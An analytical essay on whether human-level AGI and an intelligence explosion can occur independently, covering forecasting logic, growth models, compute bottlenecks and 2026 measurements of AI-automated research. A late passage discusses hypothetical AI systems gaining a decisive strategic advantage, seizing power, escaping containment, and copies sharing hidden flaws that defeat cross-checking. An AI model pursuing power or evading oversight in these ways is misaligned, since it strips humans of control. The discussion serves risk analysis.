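Chalmers noted that the recursive process also need not start at human level. It could start with a system much less intelligent overall than a person, if that system could design a significantly better one, which could then do the same. He did not think it obvious that any such system could exist, and called humans the clearest case of something able to amplify intelligence. Still, a proof that people could never design a human-level machine themselves would not rule one out, because they might design a less intelligent system whose successors reach that level.

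### The four combinations

Combining the two forecasts gives four possible futures, one of which is a contradiction in the endpoint sense.

| Future | Explosion in the endpoint sense | Explosion in the process sense | What it could look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI and an explosion | Possible | Possible | AI takes over AI research, and its successors soon surpass humans at everything |
| AGI but no explosion | Possible | Possible | Machines match humans after decades of steady work, and progress stays steady |
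| An explosion but no AGI | Contradictory | Possible | AI research speeds up enormously, then stalls with some human abilities still unmatched |
| Neither | Possible | Possible | AI improves gradually, or stops improving, and never closes its last gaps |

If human-level AGI is never reached, there can be no explosion in the endpoint sense, because any superintelligence is at least human-level. The reverse does not follow, because human-level AGI could exist without an explosion.

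This entailment holds only if "superintelligence" and "AGI" cover the same range of tasks. If a company announced a "mathematical superintelligence", we could not infer from this whether human-level AGI had arrived.

In the process sense, denying the singularity doesn't entail denying AGI, and denying AGI doesn't entail denying the singularity. AGI could arrive through slow work, without an explosion. Less obviously, an explosion could happen without AGI, as one version of Chalmers's argument helps to show. Instead of general intelligence, this version needs only some ability, which he calls *G*, that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it can build systems with more still. Programming might be such an ability. For the result to matter much, *G* must also be correlated with other abilities we care about, and Chalmers lists the failure of this correlation among the obstacles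 to a singularity. Programming ability might explode, for example, while the ability to make peace or solve social problems barely improved. He suspects that enough abilities would improve along with *G* to make any explosion interesting, but even a very interesting explosion could leave out something that human-level AGI requires.

AI research is a plausible candidate for this kind of lopsided growth. Chan and colleagues think AI may automate it before most other work because it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and takes place inside companies that know their own workflows in detail. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) develops a model in which progress can keep accelerating even though AI can never do some research tasks.

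Making AI more efficient is also different from making it more capable. Ord points out that some recent models of an intelligence explosion describe an "efficiency explosion", in which the same computers do more and more work of the same quality. A thousandfold efficiency gain within a few months would be an extraordinary acceleration, but if a system cannot learn from months of experience, a thousand copies of it cannot necessarily do so either.

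### Mistakes that follow from confusing the two

Four bad arguments are easy to make here, and each has a standard name in logic.

- "AGI would set off an explosion. AGI is never coming, so there will be no explosion." This is denying the antecedent. Something short of AGI might set off an explosion in the process sense. In the endpoint sense the conclusion is true if AGI is never coming, but it follows from the meaning of "superintelligence" and not from the claim about what AGI would set off.
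- "An explosion would bring AGI. There will be no explosion, so AGI is not coming either." This denies the antecedent as well, with the two events swapped. It overlooks the slow route.
- "There can't be an explosion without AGI. AGI is coming, so an explosion is too." This is affirming the consequent. You can't bake bread without flour, but a delivery of flour does not guarantee any bread.
- "An intelligence explosion means superintelligence. Superintelligence is impossible, so AI progress will never suddenly speed up." This is equivocation. It starts with the endpoint sense and finishes with the process sense.

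The last of these probably does the most harm, because the speaker may be right about superintelligence and still be unprepared for five years of AI progress in four months.

### Would the same obstacle stop both?

A sceptic who avoids all four mistakes can still connect the two denials by arguing that whatever prevents AGI would probably prevent an explosion too. This argument is not needed for the endpoint sense, but it is a serious one for the process sense, where its strength depends on why AGI never arrives.

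*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* predicts that the rapid growth of generative AI will flatten out well short of superhuman AGI, until researchers find ways to add abilities such as memory. If correct, this counts against the forecasts of both human-level AGI and the Singularity, at least for a while. The paper also observes that no recursive process in Earth's history has ever spiralled completely out of control, because each has met some limit. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a process can go a long way before it meets its limit. Photosynthetic bacteria, for example, filled the atmosphere with oxygen before they met theirs.

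If Penrose is right, AGI is impossible in principle for ordinary digital computers. This would block an intelligence explosion only if enough of AI research depended on whatever those computers lack. People could supply the missing insight, though they might then become the bottleneck. Penrose's view also leaves room for AGI on other kinds of machine. Chalmers notes that if the brain relies on unusual quantum processes, engineers might learn to build artificial systems that use the same ones.

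If AGI is possible but impracticable, whether an explosion could still happen depends more on the particular obstacle. A shortage of training data might leave AI permanently bad at work where feedback is slow or unclear, but feedback in AI research is often quick. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents can test a change, observe the result and keep whatever speeds up their own progress. So this shortage could prevent AGI without preventing an explosion. A general shortage of computing power for experiments, however, could hold back both.

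Physical limits on computing are another possible obstacle. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the software feedback loop alone could raise "effective compute" by about 13 orders of magnitude, or a factor of ten trillion, and that better chip technology could add about 6 more. Effective compute combines raw computing power with how efficiently software uses it. These rough figures suggest that physical limits are too far away to prevent an explosion from starting, but the limits could still end it before it reached AGI. If AGI needed 15 orders of magnitude more effective compute and only the software loop ran, effective compute would grow ten-trillion-fold and still be 100 times too small.

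Some sceptics think that AGI is out of reach because language models are the wrong kind of system. *An AI skeptic's case for recursive self-improvement* is by someone who leans towards this view and doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen in the next few years. But it argues that even if language models are a dead end, they could help researchers find the right kind of system sooner, because they are good at the mathematics and programming that all AI research involves.

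The possibility that AI will speed up research also shows that one common argument is circular. Suppose someone argues that AGI needs another three hundred years of research, that civilisation will not last that long, and that there will therefore be neither AGI nor an intelligence explosion. That estimate assumes today's pace of research. At a hundred times that pace, the work would take three years. The case against AGI therefore already assumes that there will be no explosion, so it can't be used to show that there won't be one.

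Whether a restriction on AI prevents AGI or an intelligence explosion depends on what it prohibits. Ord's list of restrictions on self-improving AI includes speed limits on how much capability may increase per month and enforced pauses when systems reach certain levels. A strict speed limit would prevent an explosion but allow AGI to arrive eventually. A permanent pause just below human level would prevent AGI, but might not slow developers down before they reached that level. Chalmers considers lack of motivation, which includes both loss of interest and active prevention, the most likely obstacle to a singularity. But when he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might try to stop such research, the consensus was that it would not, for fear that another country would get there first.

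A catastrophe that destroys civilisation before an intelligence explosion would prevent both the explosion and human-level AGI. But the explosion could also come first and cause the catastrophe. For example, AI research could accelerate dramatically and produce systems that are superb at designing pathogens, leading to a disaster that ends all further research. The explosion would then be the reason human-level AGI was never reached.

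So the shared-cause argument is strong if AGI is never reached because of an early catastrophe, a ban that covers automated research, or a general failure of AI progress. It is weak if AGI is never reached because AI lacks a few abilities that AI research doesn't require.

### Putting numbers on it

Let A be "human-level AGI arrives at some point" and E be "an intelligence explosion happens at some point". The probability of an explosion is the sum of two parts:

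P(E) = P(E given A) × P(A) + P(E given not A) × P(not A)

In the endpoint sense the second part is zero, so P(E) can never exceed P(A). A forecaster who gives AGI a 30% chance and an explosion ending in superintelligence a 40% chance has made a mistake, whatever the evidence. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, and it is easy to commit because a detailed story often feels more likely than a vague one, even though it requires more things to be true.

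Suppose P(A) is 0.6 and P(E given A) is 0.5. The table shows the probability of each of the four futures, first assuming an explosion is impossible without AGI, then assuming it has a 10% chance if AGI never arrives.

| Future | P(E given not A) = 0 | P(E given not A) = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI and an explosion | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| AGI but no explosion | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| An explosion but no AGI | 0 | 0.04 |
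| Neither | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The 0.1 could come from considering why AGI might never arrive. Someone might think that, if it never does, there is an even chance that the cause would also prevent an explosion, as an early catastrophe would. Otherwise, the cause is a lasting gap in ability, which leaves a 20% chance of an explosion. The overall chance of an explosion is then half of 20%, or 0.1.

The two forecasters give an explosion similar total probabilities, 30% and 34%, so they would barely notice that they disagreed. But if they became certain that AGI will never arrive, one would have to lower the probability of an explosion to zero, while the other would still put it at 10%, which is far too high to ignore for an event this drastic.

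On these numbers, if both forecasters became certain that there would never be an explosion, they would also consider AGI less likely, though this wouldn't rule AGI out. The first would lower the probability of AGI from 60% to about 43% (0.30 / 0.70), and the second to about 45% (0.30 / 0.66).

In the process sense, someone can think an explosion is more likely than AGI without contradiction, though that may be a strange view. Suppose they give AGI only a 20% chance, and give an explosion a 90% chance if AGI arrives and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Their total probability for an explosion is then 0.18 + 0.24, or 42%.

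### Why dates matter

"If there is an explosion, there is AGI" leaves open which comes first. The usual story puts AGI first. In Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, for example, hundreds of millions of AGIs automate AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. But systems that fall short of AGI might start the acceleration, and AGI might be one of its products.

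If AI speeds up research before AGI arrives, a forecast of AGI can be badly wrong even if its author judged the difficulty correctly. Suppose AGI is thirty years of research away at today's pace, and after five years AI makes research ten times faster. The remaining twenty-five years of work then take two and a half, so AGI arrives after seven and a half years. In this case the explosion starts before AGI and brings it forward, so it would be a mistake to reason that an explosion must be at least thirty years away because AGI is.

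Forecasts with deadlines therefore need more care than forecasts about "ever". Superintelligence can't exist by the end of 2031 unless human-level AGI also does, so for any date the probability of superintelligence can't exceed the probability of AGI. The probability that an explosion has started can exceed it, because an explosion could start before AGI arrives. A forecaster could consistently give a 30% chance that an explosion has begun by the end of 2031 and only a 20% chance that AGI has arrived by then, even if they are sure that every explosion ends in superintelligence. Between the two events, people would see AI progress accelerating without AGI, and might not be able to tell whether AGI was months away or the acceleration was about to stall.

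## Human-level AGI without an intelligence explosion

Machines might one day match people at virtually every cognitive task and then keep improving at an ordinary pace. The main reason to expect this is that research tends to get harder as it goes on. The main counterargument is that AI would by then be doing the research, and a workforce made of software could grow much faster than any human profession.

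### Walsh's six arguments

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Walsh (2016) predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but thought a singularity improbable. He used "singularity" to mean the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, soon exceeding ours by orders of magnitude. Without a singularity, he wrote, people might have to program much of a superhuman machine themselves. Yampolskiy (2017), also a computer scientist, replied to each of Walsh's six arguments in *The Singularity May Be Near*. Yampolskiy had raised much the same objections to a singularity in 2015 but leaned towards expecting one.

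Walsh first argues that he thinks speed alone is not enough for intelligence. He adapts Vinge's example of a sped-up dog, which would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has tried, and that a dog with thousands of years of training might play a decent game. This dispute has little bearing on human-level AGI, which, unlike a dog, could already do research. Doing a year's thinking in a week would speed up that research, at least until the AGI had to wait for an experiment.

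Walsh also sees no reason why human intelligence should be a tipping point. Yampolskiy answers with the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a person with unlimited time and paper could compute anything that any computer can. But a laptop with unlimited memory could do the same, so the thesis doesn't show that an explosion would start at human level. Walsh's point is sound, although it means the tipping point could be below human level as well as above it.

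One of his strongest arguments, in his own view, is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving at it. By 2016 deep learning had transformed speech recognition but had not improved deep learning itself. Yampolskiy replied that a superintelligence would by definition be better than us at AI research too, but he still called this probably the strongest of the six objections. The argument is much weaker now, because AI already does much of the work of building its successors, and a human-level AGI could by definition do AI research as well as people can. It is still uncertain how much each round of research would achieve.

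Walsh expects diminishing returns, perhaps with each gain half the one before, so that the total stays bounded. Yampolskiy points out that gains can shrink and still add up to infinity, as they do in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … But this series grows so slowly that its total takes 12,367 terms to pass 10. A machine that improved this way once a month would need about a thousand years to become ten times as capable as it was at the start.

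Walsh's other two arguments are about limits. Physical laws constrain any machine, and he sees little reason to assume that the ceiling on intelligence is far above us. Yampolskiy thinks the ceiling may be too far away to matter. In chess and Go, at least, it was well above the best humans. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* allows for between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains after AI takes over AI research, a very wide range, but even the low end is a large gain. Walsh also argues that no amount of progress will let a computer solve provably unsolvable problems. Yampolskiy is right that superintelligence does not require solving them, since people can't solve them either.

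### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis more precisely, as the prediction that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He gives five reasons to doubt it.

He first argues that such growth would be extraordinary, so predicting it requires extraordinary evidence, and a trend that fits the past is not enough. For example, a well-known 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

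His second reason is that good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the productivity of their research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014, so they needed more people and money to keep up that pace. AI developers have used up some easy gains too. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicated text from training data, which a developer can only do once.

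Thorstad's third and fourth reasons are bottlenecks and physical constraints. If nine-tenths of a process can run infinitely fast but the last tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process gets only ten times faster. New hardware needs mines, factories and electricity, and today's transistors are only about ten times the width of an atom.

Finally, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has raised Elo ratings, the standard measure of a player's strength, only linearly.

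Thorstad then shows that the best-known philosophical arguments do little to meet this burden. Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis by arguing that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average human, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designs nothing important. But this is a single example from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Nick Bostrom derives explosive growth by assuming that machine capacity doubles every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. The semiconductor figures contradict this assumption, because the effort rose enormously.

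These criticisms of Chalmers and Bostrom are convincing, but the positive case is more mixed. Ord points out that Elo ratings are logarithmic, so linear growth in a chess player's rating means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A gain of 400 points multiplies those odds by ten at any starting level. Linear growth in Elo therefore can't show that returns are poor.

Thorstad's example of a bottleneck also leaves room for rapid progress. If AI research became ten times faster and never accelerated again, three years of progress would take less than four months. That would be an intelligence explosion in the process sense, even though Thorstad could correctly say that growth had not kept accelerating. His arguments are much stronger against an explosion that continues to vast superintelligence than against one that compresses several years of progress into a few months.

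The best reply to his point about ideas is that they do get harder to find, but progress need not slow as a result. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), feedback from automated research could still overcome diminishing returns. Finding the next idea might take twice as much work as finding the last one, but progress won't slow if there are three times as many researchers by then. The outcome depends on whether the number of researchers grows faster than the work needed to find each new idea.

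### When progress accelerates

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research drives technology:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

*A* is the quality of AI software, for example how much work it can do with a given amount of computing power. *E* is the research effort going into improving it. The left-hand side is how fast *A* rises.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers repeating one another's work or getting in one another's way. Twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast if λ is 1, but only about 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the same number of researchers, each doubling of *A* divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β.

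Chan and colleagues derive the condition for acceleration roughly as follows:

1. Divide both sides by *A* to get the growth rate, which is E^λ / A^β. If the number of researchers never changes, *E* is fixed and growth slows as *A* rises.
2. Now let AI do all the research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, so E = kA for some constant *k*.
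3. Substitute this into the growth rate, which becomes k^λ × A^(λ−β).
4. This rises as *A* rises only if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

The ratio *r* is the returns to research effort, roughly the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Ord uses the same letter for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β, which we will call *p*. *r* and *p* pass 1 at the same moment, but their values otherwise differ, so a value from one paper can't be used in the other.

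Suppose the first doubling of software quality after full automation takes one year. The table compares the results if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4 with the results if λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort, r | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Exponent, p | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Time for the second doubling | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Time until software is about 1,000 times better | 5.8 years | 20 years |
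| Time for the next doubling after that | 3 months | 4 years |

With λ at 0.6, each doubling takes about 87% as long as the one before, and in theory *A* becomes infinite after 7.7 years. Human-level AGI without an explosion could look like the case where λ is 0.4, in which software never stops improving but each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last.

Even then, progress could speed up sharply at first. Suppose automation suddenly replaces thousands of human researchers with millions of AI researchers, a thousandfold increase. With λ at 0.4, research becomes about 16 times faster, because 1,000^0.4 is about 16. If software had been doubling every year, the next five doublings would take about five months in total, despite an *r* of only 0.67. So an *r* below 1 rules out endless acceleration but does not by itself rule out an explosion in the process sense. Gradual automation would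 spread the jump over a longer period.

By this equation, Thorstad's semiconductor example is less discouraging than it sounds. From 1971 to 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. That implies an *r* of about 5, far above the threshold, in an industry that economists cite as a prime example of ideas getting harder to find. But this measure of effort includes spending on equipment, which AI researchers could not supply just by thinking, and new chips take years to reach a data centre. AI software may also have different returns.

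### Faster than exponential without becoming infinite

If *p* is greater than 1, the equation predicts a vertical asymptote, a date by which *A* passes every finite value. Ord shows that this asymptote depends on the form of the equation. If *A* grows at a rate proportional to A × log(A) instead of a power of *A*, it eventually grows faster than every exponential but stays finite on every date. This could happen, for example, if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew.

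That kind of growth needs a fairly special formula, but it becomes the normal case once we account for AI improving in steps. Someone has to design a system, train it and put it to work before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, however short, only a finite number of generations fit into any year. Each adds a finite amount, so there can be no asymptote, no matter how large the gains become.

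An asymptote requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough that their sum is finite. Halving the time at every step, as in Yudkowsky's example, is quick enough, but times of 1 month, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on add up to infinity. The size of each gain matters little. At one generation a month, Yampolskiy's series of shrinking gains took a thousand years to reach a total of 10. If the first generation took a month and each one after that took 10% less time than the one before, the same series would pass every limit within ten months.

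Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Large training runs can take three months or more today, and new chipmaking methods can take decades to develop. He suggests that an explosion might instead go through several phases. AI progress would be exponential while humans do the research, then accelerate as AI takes over and generation times fall. Once they can fall no further, progress would become exponential again, at a much faster rate, and then level off as the improvements run out.

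The lack of an asymptote is therefore little reassurance. If each generation doubled software efficiency and the generation time stopped shrinking at one week, efficiency would never become infinite, but it would double 52 times in a year. Ord warns that even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of human-paced progress every year and many of the same dangers.

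His results also make an explosion harder to recognise. A measure of AI ability could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and continue in that pattern forever without reaching a singularity. Whether growth becomes infinite depends on the whole future course of the curve, so measurements from a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity.

### How good are the estimates of r?

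Chan and colleagues use estimates of *r* from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models are between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed AI progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes about 76% as long as the one before.

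The uncertainty is large. For language models, the 90% interval runs from about 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields extend down to 0.73 and 0.38, where progress would fade.

The calculation also uses an unusually high λ. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, whereas the usual assumption is that duplicated work keeps λ at 1 or below. If λ were exactly 1 and β stayed at 1.01, *r* would be 0.99 and the acceleration would disappear. The true value may not be 0.99, because λ and β are estimated from the same data and a lower λ would probably change the estimate of β. But a forecast of tenfold acceleration should not depend on a value of λ that the theory normally excludes.

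Ho and Whitfill acknowledge several weaknesses in their analysis. They measured research effort by counting published papers, which misses ideas from neighbouring fields, such as the computer vision work that inspired a technique used in many language models. They had only average rates of software progress, so they had to assume that it was steady. The Jones equation was also designed for economies in which research grows by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows a thousandfold.

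The estimate could also be too high or too low for other reasons. Computing power grew rapidly in the same years, so some apparent software progress may have come from bigger computers, which would make the true *r* lower. But the estimates mostly treat better AI as more researchers rather than cleverer ones. If one brilliant researcher can do what a thousand mediocre ones cannot, improvements in ability could speed up progress more than the equation predicts.

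### Computing power and crowded research

AI systems doing research would need computers to test their ideas as well as to run on, and Ho and Whitfill made a rough correction for this. About two-thirds of leading companies' research spending goes on computing power. If extra researchers can only partly make up for a lack of it, *r* falls to about a third of its previous value. The central estimates would then be roughly 0.4 to 0.6, all below the threshold.

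Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers can replace computing power, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce computing power, but if it is below 1, progress stalls. They used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If companies respond to such a change by using far more computing power per researcher, the two are good substitutes.

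Their basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would leave an explosion possible. A second model, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, gave −0.10. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would mean that extra researchers are almost useless without extra experiments. On that model, an explosion would require ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves, in which case human researchers alone could have caused one.

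In the second model, more efficient software doesn't increase the number of meaningful experiments companies can run. It reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, but it also lets companies train larger systems, and meaningful tests have to grow at the same rate. The dispute is therefore about whether small experiments reliably predict what will work at full scale. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases, and that AI might find better ways to do so.

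The data cannot settle this, with only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make their second result badly wrong.

Even a real compute bottleneck might not limit software progress soon enough to prevent an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through one version of the economists' argument, in which unlimited AI labour could speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. At that pace, five years of progress would take two months.

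Another obstacle is that so many researchers are hard to use at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. However many engineers work there, its productivity will not double in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then start again. The standard equation ignores this and implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. The sixteenfold jump in the earlier example relies on the same assumption.

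Trammell therefore adds the technology that lets researchers divide up their work and combine the results. If this technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual forecasts of an explosion still hold. If it improves more slowly but still faster than AI software, an explosion happens but takes longer. If it improves only at an ordinary exponential rate, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody knows which of these cases is realistic. AI systems doing research have some advantages over people, since a new copy can start work immediately with everything its predecessor knew, but copies of one system tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

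The broader models disagree about how soon the feedback could become strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes the money that a growing economy can put back into research. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that today's feedback loops are too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, although they seem to be getting stronger. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), by two of the same researchers, lists shortages of data, computing power and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might not last, but does not present the evidence for any of them as overwhelming.

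AGI without an explosion is therefore a serious possibility, particularly if important experiments have to keep getting bigger. But nobody has shown that it is the likely outcome. The arguments for it mostly support a limit on how long progress could accelerate, and are much weaker evidence against a few years of extremely fast progress.

### Risks that remain without an explosion

Human-level AGI would be dangerous even if it never became much more intelligent, because people could copy it. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers. The computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 to do a day of research. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's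 systems.

The number of AI workers could grow enormously without an intelligence explosion. In the example with an *r* of 0.67, software becomes about a thousand times more efficient in twenty years. The computers that ran 20 million AI workers at the start could then run 20 billion, more than twice the number of people alive today, even if none of the workers were smarter than a human expert.

A workforce of that size could transform other technologies, including weapons. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would require research effort to rise at least 600-fold. Even in the paper's conservative scenario, effort rises ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. Crowding and slow laboratory experiments would reduce the effect, but they would have to waste almost all of that effort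 to prevent a century of progress in a decade.

Copies of an AI system can also fail together. If one person in a thousand would sabotage a power station, a company can protect itself by making sure nobody works alone. Having one copy of an AI system check another may achieve nothing, because a million copies can all share the same hidden flaw.

Even without an intelligence explosion, an AI system might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to pursue its own goals without effective human interference. Writers often assume that the explosion would have to come first, but AlexMennen (2017), in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, argues that the order depends on which skill AI develops sooner. The advantage comes first if AI gets better than people at gaining power before it gets sufficiently better than them at building AI. For example, the system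 might discover a vulnerability that no human would think of, or become so good at some other kind of engineering that its machines outcompete ours. Kaj Sotala had explored the same possibility a year earlier.

A capable system could also have a reason not to start an intelligence explosion. If it could not ensure that a more intelligent successor would share its goals, building one might defeat those goals. Such a system would stay at roughly its current level of intelligence and could still be hostile to us.

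If an AI system gained power slowly, people would have more chances to stop it. AlexMennen expects that such a system would have a smaller advantage over humans and would be more likely to fail if it tried to take power, so trying to contain it would be worthwhile. He considers containment almost hopeless after an intelligence explosion. People would also have more time to notice that something was wrong. But several AI systems might gain power over humanity at around the same time, with none able to dominate the others, and shutting down any one of them would not solve the problem.

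Thorstad welcomes arguments for existential risk that don't assume an intelligence explosion, but thinks their proponents have more to prove. If AI advances slowly, rivals have time to catch up, so it is harder to see how one system could take over the world. If AI lacks godlike abilities, proponents have to explain how hacking, money and persuasion could lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment rather than a lesser disaster. He adds that even an attempt to kill everyone with every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

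These demands are reasonable, and the number of copies only partly meets them. Twenty billion expert workers could do far more damage than one brilliant machine confined to a single building, but they would still need factories, weapons or human helpers, and they might not all be on the same side. The case for existential catastrophe is therefore weaker without an intelligence explosion, although the case for wars and other global disasters may be nearly as strong.

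Thorstad adds that if the danger is far in the future, it may be better to leave the problem to people who will know more about the technology. Whether it is far off depends on when human-level AGI arrives, and we can infer little about that date from doubts about an intelligence explosion. If AGI arrived in 2030 and then improved only slowly, there would be more time to respond to superintelligence, but no extra time to prepare for the first million copies of the human-level system.

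## An intelligence explosion without human-level AGI

AI could take over AI research while remaining bad at other human tasks. Whether AI that falls short of human-level AGI could lead to an intelligence explosion in the process sense depends mainly on which abilities it lacks. A system that can never settle a dispute between neighbours might still be able to do all of AI research, but not if it can also never choose a promising experiment.

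### Why AI research might come first

AI research suits automation because it is mostly digital, easy to measure and well documented. For example, a computer can check whether rewritten training code still works and how much faster it runs, so an agent can try hundreds of changes and keep the best. Little of the work in a primary school can be tested this way. Chan and colleagues add that companies have a commercial motive, because automating its own research would give a company a major advantage over competitors.

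One of Anthropic's regular tests shows how much a clear score helps. Anthropic gives its AI model, Claude, code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These multiples depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so nobody should expect real training runs to speed up 52-fold.

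Broader measures also rose quickly in 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI leads reached 26% in August, according to an index the company introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Tadepalli reports that Anthropic sorted its work on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI has automated each one. AI "leads" a task when it can complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but it does not yet work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

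By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, the agents' total running time had been below the humans' total working time. An hour of an agent's time may achieve much more or much less than an hour of a person's, so these figures don't measure the agents' share of the research. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI considers its agents good enough to count as a "research intern" and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

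All this activity matters only if AI itself improves faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Employees with access to the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive.

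The figures of 12 and 1.9 measure different things. The employees were describing the latest internal model, whereas the benchmark scores cover a whole year. People also often overestimate how much AI helps them, and someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. METR nevertheless saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

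An intelligence explosion would mean making years of progress in months, not just two years of progress in one. For that, AI would have to take over more of the work that people still do, and much of that work is deciding what to do. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a tiny fraction of what the agents write. Anthropic tested this judgement by giving its models partial records of real research sessions and asking what to do next. At 129 points where the researcher had gone on to take a wrong turn, Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time at 127 points where the researcher had chosen well.

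### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli's model shows how an explosion could happen even if people always do some of the research. The standard equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. It implies, for example, that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

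He therefore divides AI research into tasks. People can do all of them, and AI can do a share α (alpha), which he calls *capability*. *Efficiency* is how much output AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. Doing an already automated task better counts as efficiency, which is not how most people use the word. Computing power and efficiency together determine *X*, the total supply of AI labour, which Tadepalli expresses as an equivalent number of human researchers. If efficiency doubles, *X* doubles without any new computers.

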